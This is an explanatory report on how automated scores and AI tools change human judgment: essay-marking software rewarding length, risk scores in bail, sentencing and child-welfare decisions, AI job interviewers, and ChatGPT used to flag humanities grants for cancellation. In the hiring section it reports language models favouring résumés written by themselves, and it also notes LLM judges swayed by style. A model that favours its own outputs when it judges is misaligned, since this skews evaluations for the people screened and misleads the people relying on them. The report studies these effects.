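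Three ETS researchers, Chaitanya Ramineni, David Williamson and Vincent Weng, looked for causes in a follow-up study of essays from 2009 and 2010. Across 4,005 issue essays from mainland China, e-rater's scores averaged 3.41 and human raters' 2.96, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely marks spread). These essays were longer than average and contained more language errors, but scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. Expert raters then re-marked the essays with the largest gaps between human and e-rater scores. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much weight to length and occasionally gave too little to content.

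They also noticed that people seemed to mark by conditional rules. A reader might, for example, refuse a high mark to any essay full of errors, however well organised it was. A weighted sum can't do that, because enough organisation will always make up for the errors. The program can therefore mark an essay differently from the readers it imitates, even when every feature it measures is one they care about.

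None of this appeared in the overall figures, which met all of ETS's standards, but it did affect how ETS used e-rater. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the program only checks the human score on each GRE essay. If the two scores disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the reported mark comes only from the human scores. Perelman's website says instead that e-rater produces one of the two scores on each essay.

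ETS accepted slightly lower agreement with human marks by using e-rater to check the human mark instead of averaging the two. Among 5,950 people who took the writing test twice, the average of one human mark and e-rater's came within half a point of the human total from the other sitting 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the checking method. Averaging would also have raised marks for candidates from mainland China. When Attali and Burstein wrote, the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, did combine e-rater's mark with a human one.

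E-rater still has some influence when it is used to check human scores. If a human reader scores a long, well-organised essay with little in it too generously, e-rater will probably give it a similar score, and nobody will read the essay again.

### Human raters and narrow rubrics

Defenders of machine scoring can reply that the human raters weren't judging argument very closely either. The teachers in Page's trial gave longer essays higher marks before any program was marking alongside them, and Education Week (1995) mentions the same tendency in describing Page's later work. Large testing programmes train raters to apply a fixed scale quickly and consistently. Unlike a fixed formula, human raters apply their criteria inconsistently over time, which ETS (2013) calls "rater drift".

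The most awkward evidence for critics comes from an ETS study of GRE essays by Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani. They removed e-rater's two vocabulary features, which left it with no information about what each question asked. On issue essays, its marks still correlated at 0.79 with a human rater's, higher than the 0.74 between two human raters. They concluded that content had not been an important consideration for the human raters. If so, the testing industry had already narrowed the criterion, and e-rater applied the same one at lower cost.

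I don't think the study shows quite that much. It measured "content" by word choice, and a sound argument and a bad one on the same question can use much the same words. On the argument essays, where reasoning should matter most, restoring the vocabulary features raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.79.

The trick essays are a more direct test, because their writers kept the measurable features and removed the sense. Human readers still agreed with each other on these essays but disagreed with the machine. They may well have rewarded length in ordinary essays, where it usually came with more substance, but they did not reward the same paragraph pasted in several times. The rubric had probably narrowed what raters looked for before the machines arrived. But if a machine marked alone, there was no longer a reader who could tell when the features no longer reflected substance.

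### Scoring with language models

Newer scoring programs use language models, so developers no longer have to choose which features to measure. They can train a model to match the marks people gave to a set of essays, or give a general-purpose chatbot a rubric and ask for a score. Both approaches take account of word order, which Page's programs largely ignored.

A model trained on human marks still has the problem in the table of five essays. If length predicts the marks in the training essays, the model can learn to reward length. A chatbot given a rubric skips that training but keeps whatever preferences it got from earlier training, and LLMs that judge the output of other AI models do respond to style. It is also harder to see what either kind of model rewards than it was with e-rater, whose ten weights Attali and Burstein could list in a table. A language model has many millions of internal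 numbers, none of them labelled "organisation", so an investigator has to rewrite essays and see which changes affect the score.

Audits so far have often started by checking whether automated marks agree with human marks and whether they differ between groups. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024), who work for the testing company Cambium Assessment, trained XLNet, a fairly early language model, to mark persuasive essays by school students. Its marks matched human marks well on three standard measures, including exact agreement. They also compared marks by gender, ethnicity and whether the student was still learning English. E-rater's record with candidates from mainland China is a good reason to compare groups, but this can't detect a preference for padding that benefits every group equally.

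Governments have reached different decisions about machine marking in school tests. Australian officials proposed it for the essays in NAPLAN, the national school assessment, either alone or alongside a human marker. Perelman (2017) argued against the plan in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, and education ministers rejected it at the end of that year. Texas adopted an automated engine in 2024 to mark written answers in its state tests. Officials distinguished the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT. People were to re-mark about a quarter of the answers, and the rest were to be marked only by the engine.

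## Risk scores in courts and child welfare

Many American courts and child welfare agencies give their staff a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. The outcome might be a defendant missing a court date or being arrested again, or a child being removed from home. The score is usually advisory, so the judge or caseworker making the decision can ignore it. Supporters of the scores rely heavily on this, arguing that more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions if people keep the final say.

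But these decisions involve more than prediction. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the chance that a defendant will disappear or commit a crime against the liberty of someone the law presumes innocent and the harm that weeks in jail would do to their job, family and legal defence. A sentence also depends on how much the offender is to blame. A child welfare agency has to weigh the chance that a child is in danger against the harm of putting a family through an intrusive and often stigmatising investigation. The score quantifies only the risk, and that prominence alone could lead judges and agencies to give risk more weight.

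### Predicting risk and weighing it

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides an official's risk-based decision into two stages. The official first estimates the risk, which the paper calls perceived risk, and then weighs that estimate against everything else to decide. A score that changes only the first stage gives the official different information, for better or worse. If the score changes the second stage, the official makes a different decision at the same perceived risk, which amounts to a change of policy without a vote.

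Comparing decisions made with and without a score is not enough to tell whether the score changed how people estimate risk or how much risk they accept. Suppose judges detain 28 per cent of a certain group of defendants before their court adopts a score and 42 per cent afterwards. The judges may have learned that these defendants are 40 per cent likely to abscond or reoffend, not 30 per cent as they had thought, and be weighing risk just as before. Or they may still put the risk at 30 per cent but have become less willing to accept it, which would produce the same court records.

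Two earlier experiments on risk scores did not account for how seeing a score affected participants' own estimates of the risk. In one, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and seeing a score led them to punish a high-risk defendant more and a low-risk defendant less. In the other, 340 judges were more likely to imprison a poor defendant, and less likely to imprison a better-off one, when they had a score.

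Green and Chen asked some participants for a risk estimate and others for a decision. Asking the same people for both could have hidden the effect the researchers wanted to measure, because being asked to estimate risk makes people think about it even if they never see a score.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed results from the 2,140 who finished and passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 considered bail cases and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. These loans are partly meant to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable bank credit, so an official who considers only the risk of default will work against part of their purpose.

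For each setting, Green and Chen built a risk model from real records, covering 47,141 felony defendants and 45,218 loans. The models were about as accurate as those that courts and lenders use. The experiment then drew on 300 cases in each setting and went as follows:

1. Half the participants saw a short profile of each case. The other half saw the same profile with the model's risk estimate, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. The model did not recommend a decision.
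2. Within each half, about a quarter of the participants predicted the risk in 40 cases, with a bonus for accuracy. The rest made decisions in 30 cases, choosing to release or detain a defendant, or to approve or reject a loan.
3. For every case, Green and Chen averaged the predictions, of which there were about 18 with the score and 18 without. They took this average as the perceived risk of the participants who had decided the same case under the same conditions.
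4. They fitted a curve that linked perceived risk to the chance of detention or rejection, once for participants with the score and once for those without.

If p is the chance of detention or rejection, the main part of the fitted equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × perceived risk

Here b is how much weight people give to risk, and a sets how strict they are overall. If the score only improves predictions, a and b should stay the same. With risk measured in steps of ten percentage points, b in the bail cases rose from 0.60 without the score to 0.87 with it, while a fell from −2.74 to −3.88. In the loan cases b hardly changed, from 0.60 to 0.65, but a rose from −4.15 to −3.41. The table gives the resulting percentages.

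| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 28.1 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| 40% | 41.6 | 39.8 | 14.7 | 30.7 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 61.1 | 23.9 | 45.8 |
| 60% | 70.2 | 78.8 | 36.3 | 61.6 |

In the bail cases, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. Compared with participants who had no score, they detained fewer defendants when they perceived the risk as below about 42 per cent, and more when they perceived it as above that. In the loan cases, participants with the score were harsher at every level of risk, which Green and Chen call greater risk aversion. The weight they gave to risk (b) barely changed, so this is closer to a shift in threshold.

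### Racial disparity and lost loans

To estimate the consequences, Green and Chen simulated decisions in more than 4,000 further cases in each setting. They compared a scenario where the score changed only people's predictions with one where it changed both stages. In the bail cases, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants grew from 5.6 percentage points in the first scenario to 7.5 in the second. Detention fell for both groups, but by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. Participants had rated Black defendants as higher risk on average, so fewer Black defendants benefited from the more lenient treatment of low-risk cases.

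In the loan cases, the rejection rate was 14.9 per cent in the first world and 23.2 per cent in the second. The difference is the study's headline figure, an 8.3-point reduction in government aid. The rejection rates that Green and Chen observed differed much less, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, and that difference could easily be chance. The 8.3-point figure reflects a benefit that the score should have brought but didn't, since it cut the average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, yet participants approved no more loans.

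A less dramatic explanation is that people making decisions paid less attention to the score than people making predictions. Someone who has to type a percentage will probably stay close to the one on the screen, but someone who has to answer yes or no may not. Green and Chen reply that this can't explain why almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often when the score was shown. But each applicant's rates rest on only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without, so chance alone would push many of the rates up.

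The same doubt applies to the bail result. Other things being equal, a previous failure to appear in court added about 28 points to a defendant's predicted risk without the score and about 20 with it. If people still had roughly the 28-point gap in mind when they made decisions, the fitted curve would look steeper even though they were weighing risk exactly as before. The experiment is clear evidence that better predictions didn't carry over into decisions as supporters of the scores assume, but weaker evidence that people came to value safety more highly.

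After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among the considerations that ought to matter. Those who had seen the score gave risk no more points than the others did. Green and Chen conclude that people didn't notice the score's influence. The result could also mean that the influence was smaller than the curves suggest.

The participants were not acting as judges or loan officers, and their decisions affected no real cases. They worked from a few facts, heard no lawyers and spent about 19 minutes on the whole exercise. A single session can't show whether an effect fades or grows once a tool becomes routine. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals respond to how a choice is framed much as other people do, and they present experiments on laypeople as a first test before a government adopts a tool. But judges also have professional habits about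 what should count in a decision, and these could protect the older criteria.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing statewide in 2002. The score conflicts with legal tradition most sharply on age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores influenced judges, leading to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges also remained lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures from the score's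 recommendations as systematic, which suggests that judges had aims other than reducing risk.

This leniency did not fully protect young people. According to the Washington Informer's report on the research, defendants under 23 were 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after the score was introduced, and their sentences grew 12 per cent longer relative to those of older defendants. Judges therefore seem to have still treated youth as a mitigating factor but given it less weight.

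The two-stage model suggests two possible explanations for this change. Judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend, and the score corrected their predictions. Or they may have begun to give risk more weight relative to immaturity. Sentencing records don't show what judges believed about the risk, so they can't separate these explanations. Virginia had also built the score into its official sentencing guidelines, so part of the change was deliberate policy, though adopting the score is different from deciding that youth should count against a defendant.

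Some judges may not have known how much a defendant's youth raised the score. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), an advocacy group's summary of work by Stevenson and the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, mentions a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool, while 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that a high score is largely due to youth may lengthen a sentence because of a fact the judge would normally treat as mitigating.

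### How caseworkers used a child welfare score

Sentencing records show what judges decided but little about how they reached those decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually direct view of the process in child welfare. It draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams decided whether each of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect needed an investigation. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use a new risk score.

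The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will leave home for foster care or another placement within two years. It draws on 460 pieces of information, mostly about a family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, but leaves out the report the team is meeting to discuss. The score is a proxy for harm, since a removal depends on what the agency does as well as what happens to the child.

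Each team first read the family's history and the new report, then discussed the case. It was supposed to look up the score only after reaching an initial view. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and took notice of very high or very low ones. They found mid-range scores of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless".

When a score contradicted their view, they usually found fault with the score. They thought it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to particular factors such as a parent's drinking, or left out context. In one case, where a mother had injured her child in an altercation, a caseworker remarked that the score would have been a 1 without the family's earlier record, because the tool had no information about the injury. Another team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because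 the agency had already looked into the old allegations.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, with scores of 16 and 20, the team moved from taking no further action towards looking into the report. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the transcripts, but the margin of error is wide, and the 95 per cent interval includes odds of an investigation up to about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when caseworkers had little experience of it and knew that researchers were watching.

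A larger study of a similar tool also found small effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions on higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time.

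The comparison has a weakness. After the tool arrived, morning teams accepted 48 per cent of reports for investigation or assessment and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk scores were the same. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked exact records of which earlier meetings took place in the morning, so they couldn't properly check whether this difference had always existed. (Vaithianathan also works at the research centre in Auckland that helped to develop the Douglas County tool.)

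The legal standard in that county concerns imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. As in Douglas County, the score leaves out the current report. If teams had deferred to the score, they would have given more weight to a family's history and less to the new allegation, without any change in the law. On this evidence, teams mostly did not defer to it.

### When discretion blocks a change and when it hides one

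The procedure in Douglas County probably helped. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and had to explain their reasoning to colleagues. They formed a view before they saw the score, which gave them something close to a reference judgment, and everyone in the room could tell when the score had changed it. They also had information that the tool lacked and could say what it was.

Bail hearings offer much less protection against a score's influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts, where a hearing typically lasts about five minutes. One judge said the reports arrived as the clerk was calling the case. Another said that with no time to read the file, he would go straight to the score. A judge who starts with the score has no earlier opinion to compare it with, and may not be able to tell afterwards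 how it affected the decision.

Some of these judges did use their discretion to give weight to other criteria. One objected to strict release conditions for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. The same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, a fact the tool left out. Like the Colorado caseworkers, one judge found only very high and very low scores helpful.

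But judges also used scores to justify what they wanted to do anyway. One admitted citing the score to defend a decision that a victim opposed. In hearings that Esthappan watched, judges whose decisions went against a score would say "despite" the score and give another reason. Political incentives also favour detention, because judges may face public anger if they release a high-scoring defendant who then commits a crime, but face little criticism for jailing a low-scoring one. Scores could therefore make bail decisions harsher even if no judge came to care more about public safety. However, Esthappan's evidence is mainly what judges said about themselves, and it does not measure whether their decisions changed.

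Officers can also use discretion before a judge sees the score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, many of them in Virginia, where local officers fill in a risk assessment before a bail hearing. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 and did not count odd jobs. Another officer described going back in borderline cases to "play with" the answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed.

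Officers can openly override the recommendation too, and some do so for reasons that have nothing to do with predicting flight or rearrest. One thought that homeless heroin users were safer in jail. Another, citing "the optics", would not recommend release for people accused of child sex offences. State guidelines ask officers to override no more than 15 per cent of recommendations and to give a written reason. Changing an answer on the form doesn't count as an override, so what looks to the judge like the output of a fixed formula may already reflect an officer's own criteria. A study that compared only scores with rulings would miss the officer's influence on the scores.

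Appeal courts may decline to examine how much a risk score influenced a sentence because the trial judge had discretion over it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes Brooks v. Commonwealth, a Virginia case from 2004. The guidelines recommended a longer sentence once they took the defendant's risk score into account, and the trial judge preferred that recommendation to the shorter one. The Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the judge was free to follow the guidelines or depart from them, and the sentence was within the legal limits of two to ten years. It did not ask how far the judge had relied on the score. Under that approach, a judge could base a sentence almost entirely on the score without making it more likely to be overturned.

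## AI interviewers and the weight recruiters give to tests

In a large experiment in the Philippines, recruiters gave less weight to the job interview, and apparently more to a written English test, when an AI had asked the interview questions. The AI asked applicants the usual questions, and a person still reviewed the answers and decided. The AI only collected evidence, whereas the risk scores used in courts and child welfare gave officials a new number to consider.

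### The experiment

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of these, 67,056 were eligible, and a computer assigned them at random: 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human one and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Hiring then went as follows:

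1. The interviewer worked through a guide of up to 14 topics, such as commuting, past jobs and expected pay. The AI, a voice agent called Anna, used the same guide. It told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision.
2. Applicants who completed the interview took a test of about 30 minutes. One part graded their written English on six levels, and the other scored attention to detail, logic and arithmetic from 0 to 100.
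3. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, and scored the interview as 1 (poor), 2 (medium) or 3 (good).
4. The recruiter decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer.

The company told recruiters to apply the same criteria whether a person or an AI conducted the interview, so a difference in the weight they gave to interviews and tests would be criterion drift. In a survey after the experiment, 63 per cent of recruiters said the interview and the tests mattered equally in their decisions, 33 per cent said the interview mattered more, and 4 per cent said the tests mattered more.

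### Estimating the weights

Jabarian and Henkel estimated the weights mainly from 9,965 walk-in applicants, who had applied in person at a recruitment centre. For people who applied online, recruiters did not have to record an interview score. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best predict who got an offer. The part that concerns the three scores is:

chance of an offer = … + 9.1 × interview + 10.8 × language + 3.4 × analytical

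+ AI × (−4.7 × interview + 2.8 × language − 0.3 × analytical)

The chance is in percentage points, and each score is in standard deviations above or below the average. AI equals 1 if the AI conducted the interview and 0 if a person did. The first line gives the weights after a human interview, and the second gives how much each weight changes after an AI interview. For example, the weight on the interview score is 9.1 after a human interview and 9.1 − 4.7 = 4.4 after an AI interview.

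A second version of the regression controls for the applicant's gender, how they had applied, and differences between recruiters, weeks, sites and jobs.

| Effect of one standard deviation on the chance of an offer (points) | Human interview | AI interview | Human interview, with controls | AI interview, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 9.1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Language test | 10.8 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
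| Analytical test | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Suppose two otherwise identical applicants each score one standard deviation above average, one in the interview and the other on the written English test. After human interviews, the applicant who did better on the test is 1.7 percentage points more likely to get an offer. After AI interviews, the gap is 9.2 points. With controls, the gaps are 1.5 and 6.6 points. Recruiters therefore gave the English test alone two to three times as much weight as an AI interview, although most of them said the interview counted at least as much as the tests.

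The fall in the interview's weight is fairly secure. It is statistically significant with and without controls, and also when Jabarian and Henkel add the online applicants whose scores recruiters recorded. The rise in the language test's weight is less certain. With controls, it just misses significance at the 5 per cent level, and in the larger sample it shrinks to 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

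The researchers do not seem to have set out to test either change. Their original analysis plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), lists comparisons of offers, interview scores and retention, but not of recruiters' weights. Researchers who look at many patterns after the fact will find some by chance, so the result needs repeating. The abstract of the August 2025 paper mentioned the greater weight on tests, but the abstract of the July 2026 version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) leaves it out and emphasises how consistent the AI's interviews were.

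Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the regression covers only applicants who reached the tests, so some of the apparent change in weights could come from comparing different sorts of applicants. Judging by the transcripts, human interviewers cut short about a quarter of interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. By the time of the language test, the groups already differed slightly, averaging 3.24 out of 6 after human interviews and 3.15 after AI ones.

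### Interviews the recruiter did not conduct

Jabarian and Henkel favour the explanation that recruiters rely less on an interview they did not conduct themselves and turn to the test as an independent source. To check this, they split the recruiters by their survey answers. The weight of the interview fell from 14.2 points to 5.6 among recruiters who considered interviews more important than tests, but only from 8.7 to 6.6 among the rest, a drop that could be due to chance.

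This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. With controls, the falls are 5.9 and 2.4 points, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The group that started higher would also have fallen further if something had reduced the weight every recruiter gave to tests by the same proportion.

Recruiters seem to have had doubts about the AI. In the survey, 61 per cent expected its interviews to be of lower quality. Yet they scored the interviews it conducted higher than their own, at 2.01 on average against 1.90, and wrote more positive comments about them. They may have liked the AI's interviews but still hesitated to base an offer on them.

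The experiment can't show whether it mattered that the interviewer was a machine, because recruiters who reviewed a human interview had always conducted it themselves. Walk-in applicants also met human interviewers face to face but spoke to the AI by telephone. A recruiter who has spent 15 minutes with someone may reasonably trust that impression more than a recording, whether a person or an AI conducted the recorded interview. To separate the effect of using an AI from the effect of reviewing someone else's interview, the company would have to give recruiters some interviews conducted by colleagues, ideally also by telephone.

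Workload may have contributed too. Among online applicants who started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI could hold interviews at any hour, so the backlog shifted to the recruiters who reviewed them. A recruiter with a backlog can read a test score at a glance, but listening to a recording takes time. Recruiters may then have given the test more weight, although the experiment did not measure how long they spent listening.

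Of the explanations on offer, discounting an interview that somebody else conducted fits the results best. It requires no particular distrust of AI.

### Compressed interview scores

Recruiters' scores also varied less after AI interviews. Among walk-in applicants, 68 per cent scored 2 after AI interviews, compared with 54 per cent after human ones. Only 15 per cent scored 1, compared with 28 per cent, and the share who scored 3 was nearly the same. The standard deviation calculated from these percentages is about 0.67 after human interviews and 0.57 after AI ones, or 16 per cent lower.

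How far the narrower spread of scores could explain the interview's smaller weight depends on how the scores were standardised. If the researchers standardised them separately for each group, and a step from 1 to 2 affected offers as much as before, the narrower spread would cut the weight by 16 per cent, from 9.1 to about 7.7. The actual figure was 4.4, so the narrower spread would explain less than a third of the fall. With controls, it would explain about half, since the weight would fall from 10.0 to 8.4 and the actual figure was 7.1.

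If they standardised all the scores together, which is more usual, a narrower spread would not by itself reduce the weight of each step. It would still reduce the interview's influence on who was hired because fewer applicants would stand out, as with the bunched originality scores in the grant example. A vaguer score can also get a smaller weight in a regression even if recruiters care about interviews as much as before.

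People may simply tend to bunch scores in the middle. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool rated the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters used a narrower range of scores than the AI and tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the later ones. But a general tendency can't explain why the recruiters in the Philippines bunched their scores more after AI interviews than after their own.

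### Better evidence

Perhaps the AI simply gave recruiters better evidence, and they used it well. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 in human interviews, even though 7 per cent failed for technical reasons and 5 per cent failed because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. Applicants also engaged in more back-and-forth and used fewer fillers such as "okay" and "got it", patterns that had been associated with offers after human interviews. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian calls this "improved signal extraction".

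The number of exchanges in an interview may predict offers partly because interviews that recruiters cut short have fewer exchanges and rarely lead to an offer. This would happen even if the number of exchanges were unrelated to the applicant's ability.

Better interviews also make the change in weights harder to explain. People should usually rely more on a source when its evidence becomes more reliable, but these recruiters relied less on interviews. The explanation works only if they lost more by not being in the room than they gained from the AI.

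Recruiters score interviews on the applicant's spoken English, customer service experience, expected pay and risk of leaving soon. The language test covers only reading and writing. If recruiters moved weight from the interview to the test, some of that weight still went to English, but spoken English and the risk of leaving probably counted for less. Both matter in a call centre, where staff spend the day talking to customers and many leave within a year.

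### Whether the hires were worse

Hiring improved on the measures the company cares about. Each figure below is a share of everyone assigned to that kind of interviewer, including people who never finished the interview.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

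These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the regression, because they keep the randomly assigned groups whole. They amount to eight more people per thousand applicants still in the job after a month. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. (Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.)

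The gain in retention came from getting more people to start. Of those who did start, 82 per cent were still there a month later, whether they had been interviewed by a human (626 of 763) or by AI (2,172 of 2,653). The company therefore found more recruits with AI interviews without losing a larger share of them in the first month.

A change in weights is therefore not necessarily for the worse, but the results don't show that the new weights were better, because the AI interviews changed several things at once. They covered more topics, screened out fewer people early and left recruiters with recordings to review. The company might have done better still if recruiters had given the AI interviews the same weight they gave human ones. To find out, it could check, separately for AI and human interviewers, whether interview scores or language scores better predict which recruits stay and do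 well.

Recruiters' opinions of interviews may deserve less weight than they usually get. Avery and colleagues checked after 12 months whether their applicants had jobs and how senior those jobs were. The AI tool's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes as the recruiters' scores. But most of the largest American companies use the same tool. If other employers had screened these applicants with it, its scores would predict who got hired partly because they had influenced those decisions.

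### How applicants respond

Applicants also react to automated hiring, which can change who is judged. When the Philippine company let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI. They had slightly weaker test results than those who picked a person, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 on the language test. If recruiters treated these interviews like the assigned ones, many applicants had no way of knowing that they were choosing the option in which their weaker English would count for more.

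Other interview formats put applicants off. Avery and colleagues randomly asked some applicants to record answers on a website with no interviewer present. Compared with no interview, this cut the share who continued with their application by 53 per cent, while a live online interview cut it by 20 per cent. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment on four real job openings, the employer invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview and only 1,108 completed it. An employer that considers only completed interviews is also selecting for willingness to do one.

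Many applicants now use LLMs to write their résumés, and some employers use LLMs to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models produce their own versions of résumés that people had written, then asked models to choose between versions. The models tended to prefer their own writing, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the content.

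The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance using a self-written résumé would have a chance of roughly 25 to 32 per cent using the employer's model. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Simple measures to stop the models from favouring text they recognised as their own cut the bias by more than half.

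Personnel psychologists would call this screening contaminated, because it gives weight to an applicant's choice of writing software, which no employer intended. These were simulations, and in real hiring a recruiter may still read the shortlisted résumés. But the recruiter never sees the résumés the model rejected, and applicants have a clear reason to guess which model an employer uses. If nearly all of them guessed correctly and wrote with that model, none would gain an advantage, and a résumé would reveal little about how well the applicant writes.

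## ChatGPT and the termination of US humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. To help choose them, an official had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether each of 1,162 projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically left out. It is harder to tell what the tool added here than in the hiring experiments, because officials introduced a new criterion and then used a language model to apply it, while the employers kept their criteria and changed only how they gathered evidence.

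*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) gives the fullest account. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the officials involved.

### How the agency normally judged grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, museums, archives and teaching. An application normally goes to a panel of expert reviewers, then to NEH staff, and then to the National Council on the Humanities, which has 26 private members appointed by the President. The NEH's chair makes the final decision, and has followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

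The law that created the NEH calls for it to support work of "substantial scholarly and cultural significance", including work on minority and tribal communities. It also requires the chair to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. After making an award, the NEH checks that the recipient spends the money as agreed. Adam Wolfson, a senior official there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

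### The 2025 review

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" grants as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the awards made since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from the scholarly societies that later sued.

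The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the President had set up to cut spending, then sent in two staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Before they met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later said he had discarded this list.

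Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the reviewers' assessments or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh considered the spreadsheet entries thorough enough.

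Fox pasted the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he recommended sparing any project whose rationale showed no real link to DEI, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters himself, under McDonald's name.

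### What the figures count

| Group of grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants on the combined DEI list (flagged by staff or ChatGPT) | 1,057 |
| Grants from the Biden years that neither had flagged | roughly 400 |
| Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel | 1,477 |
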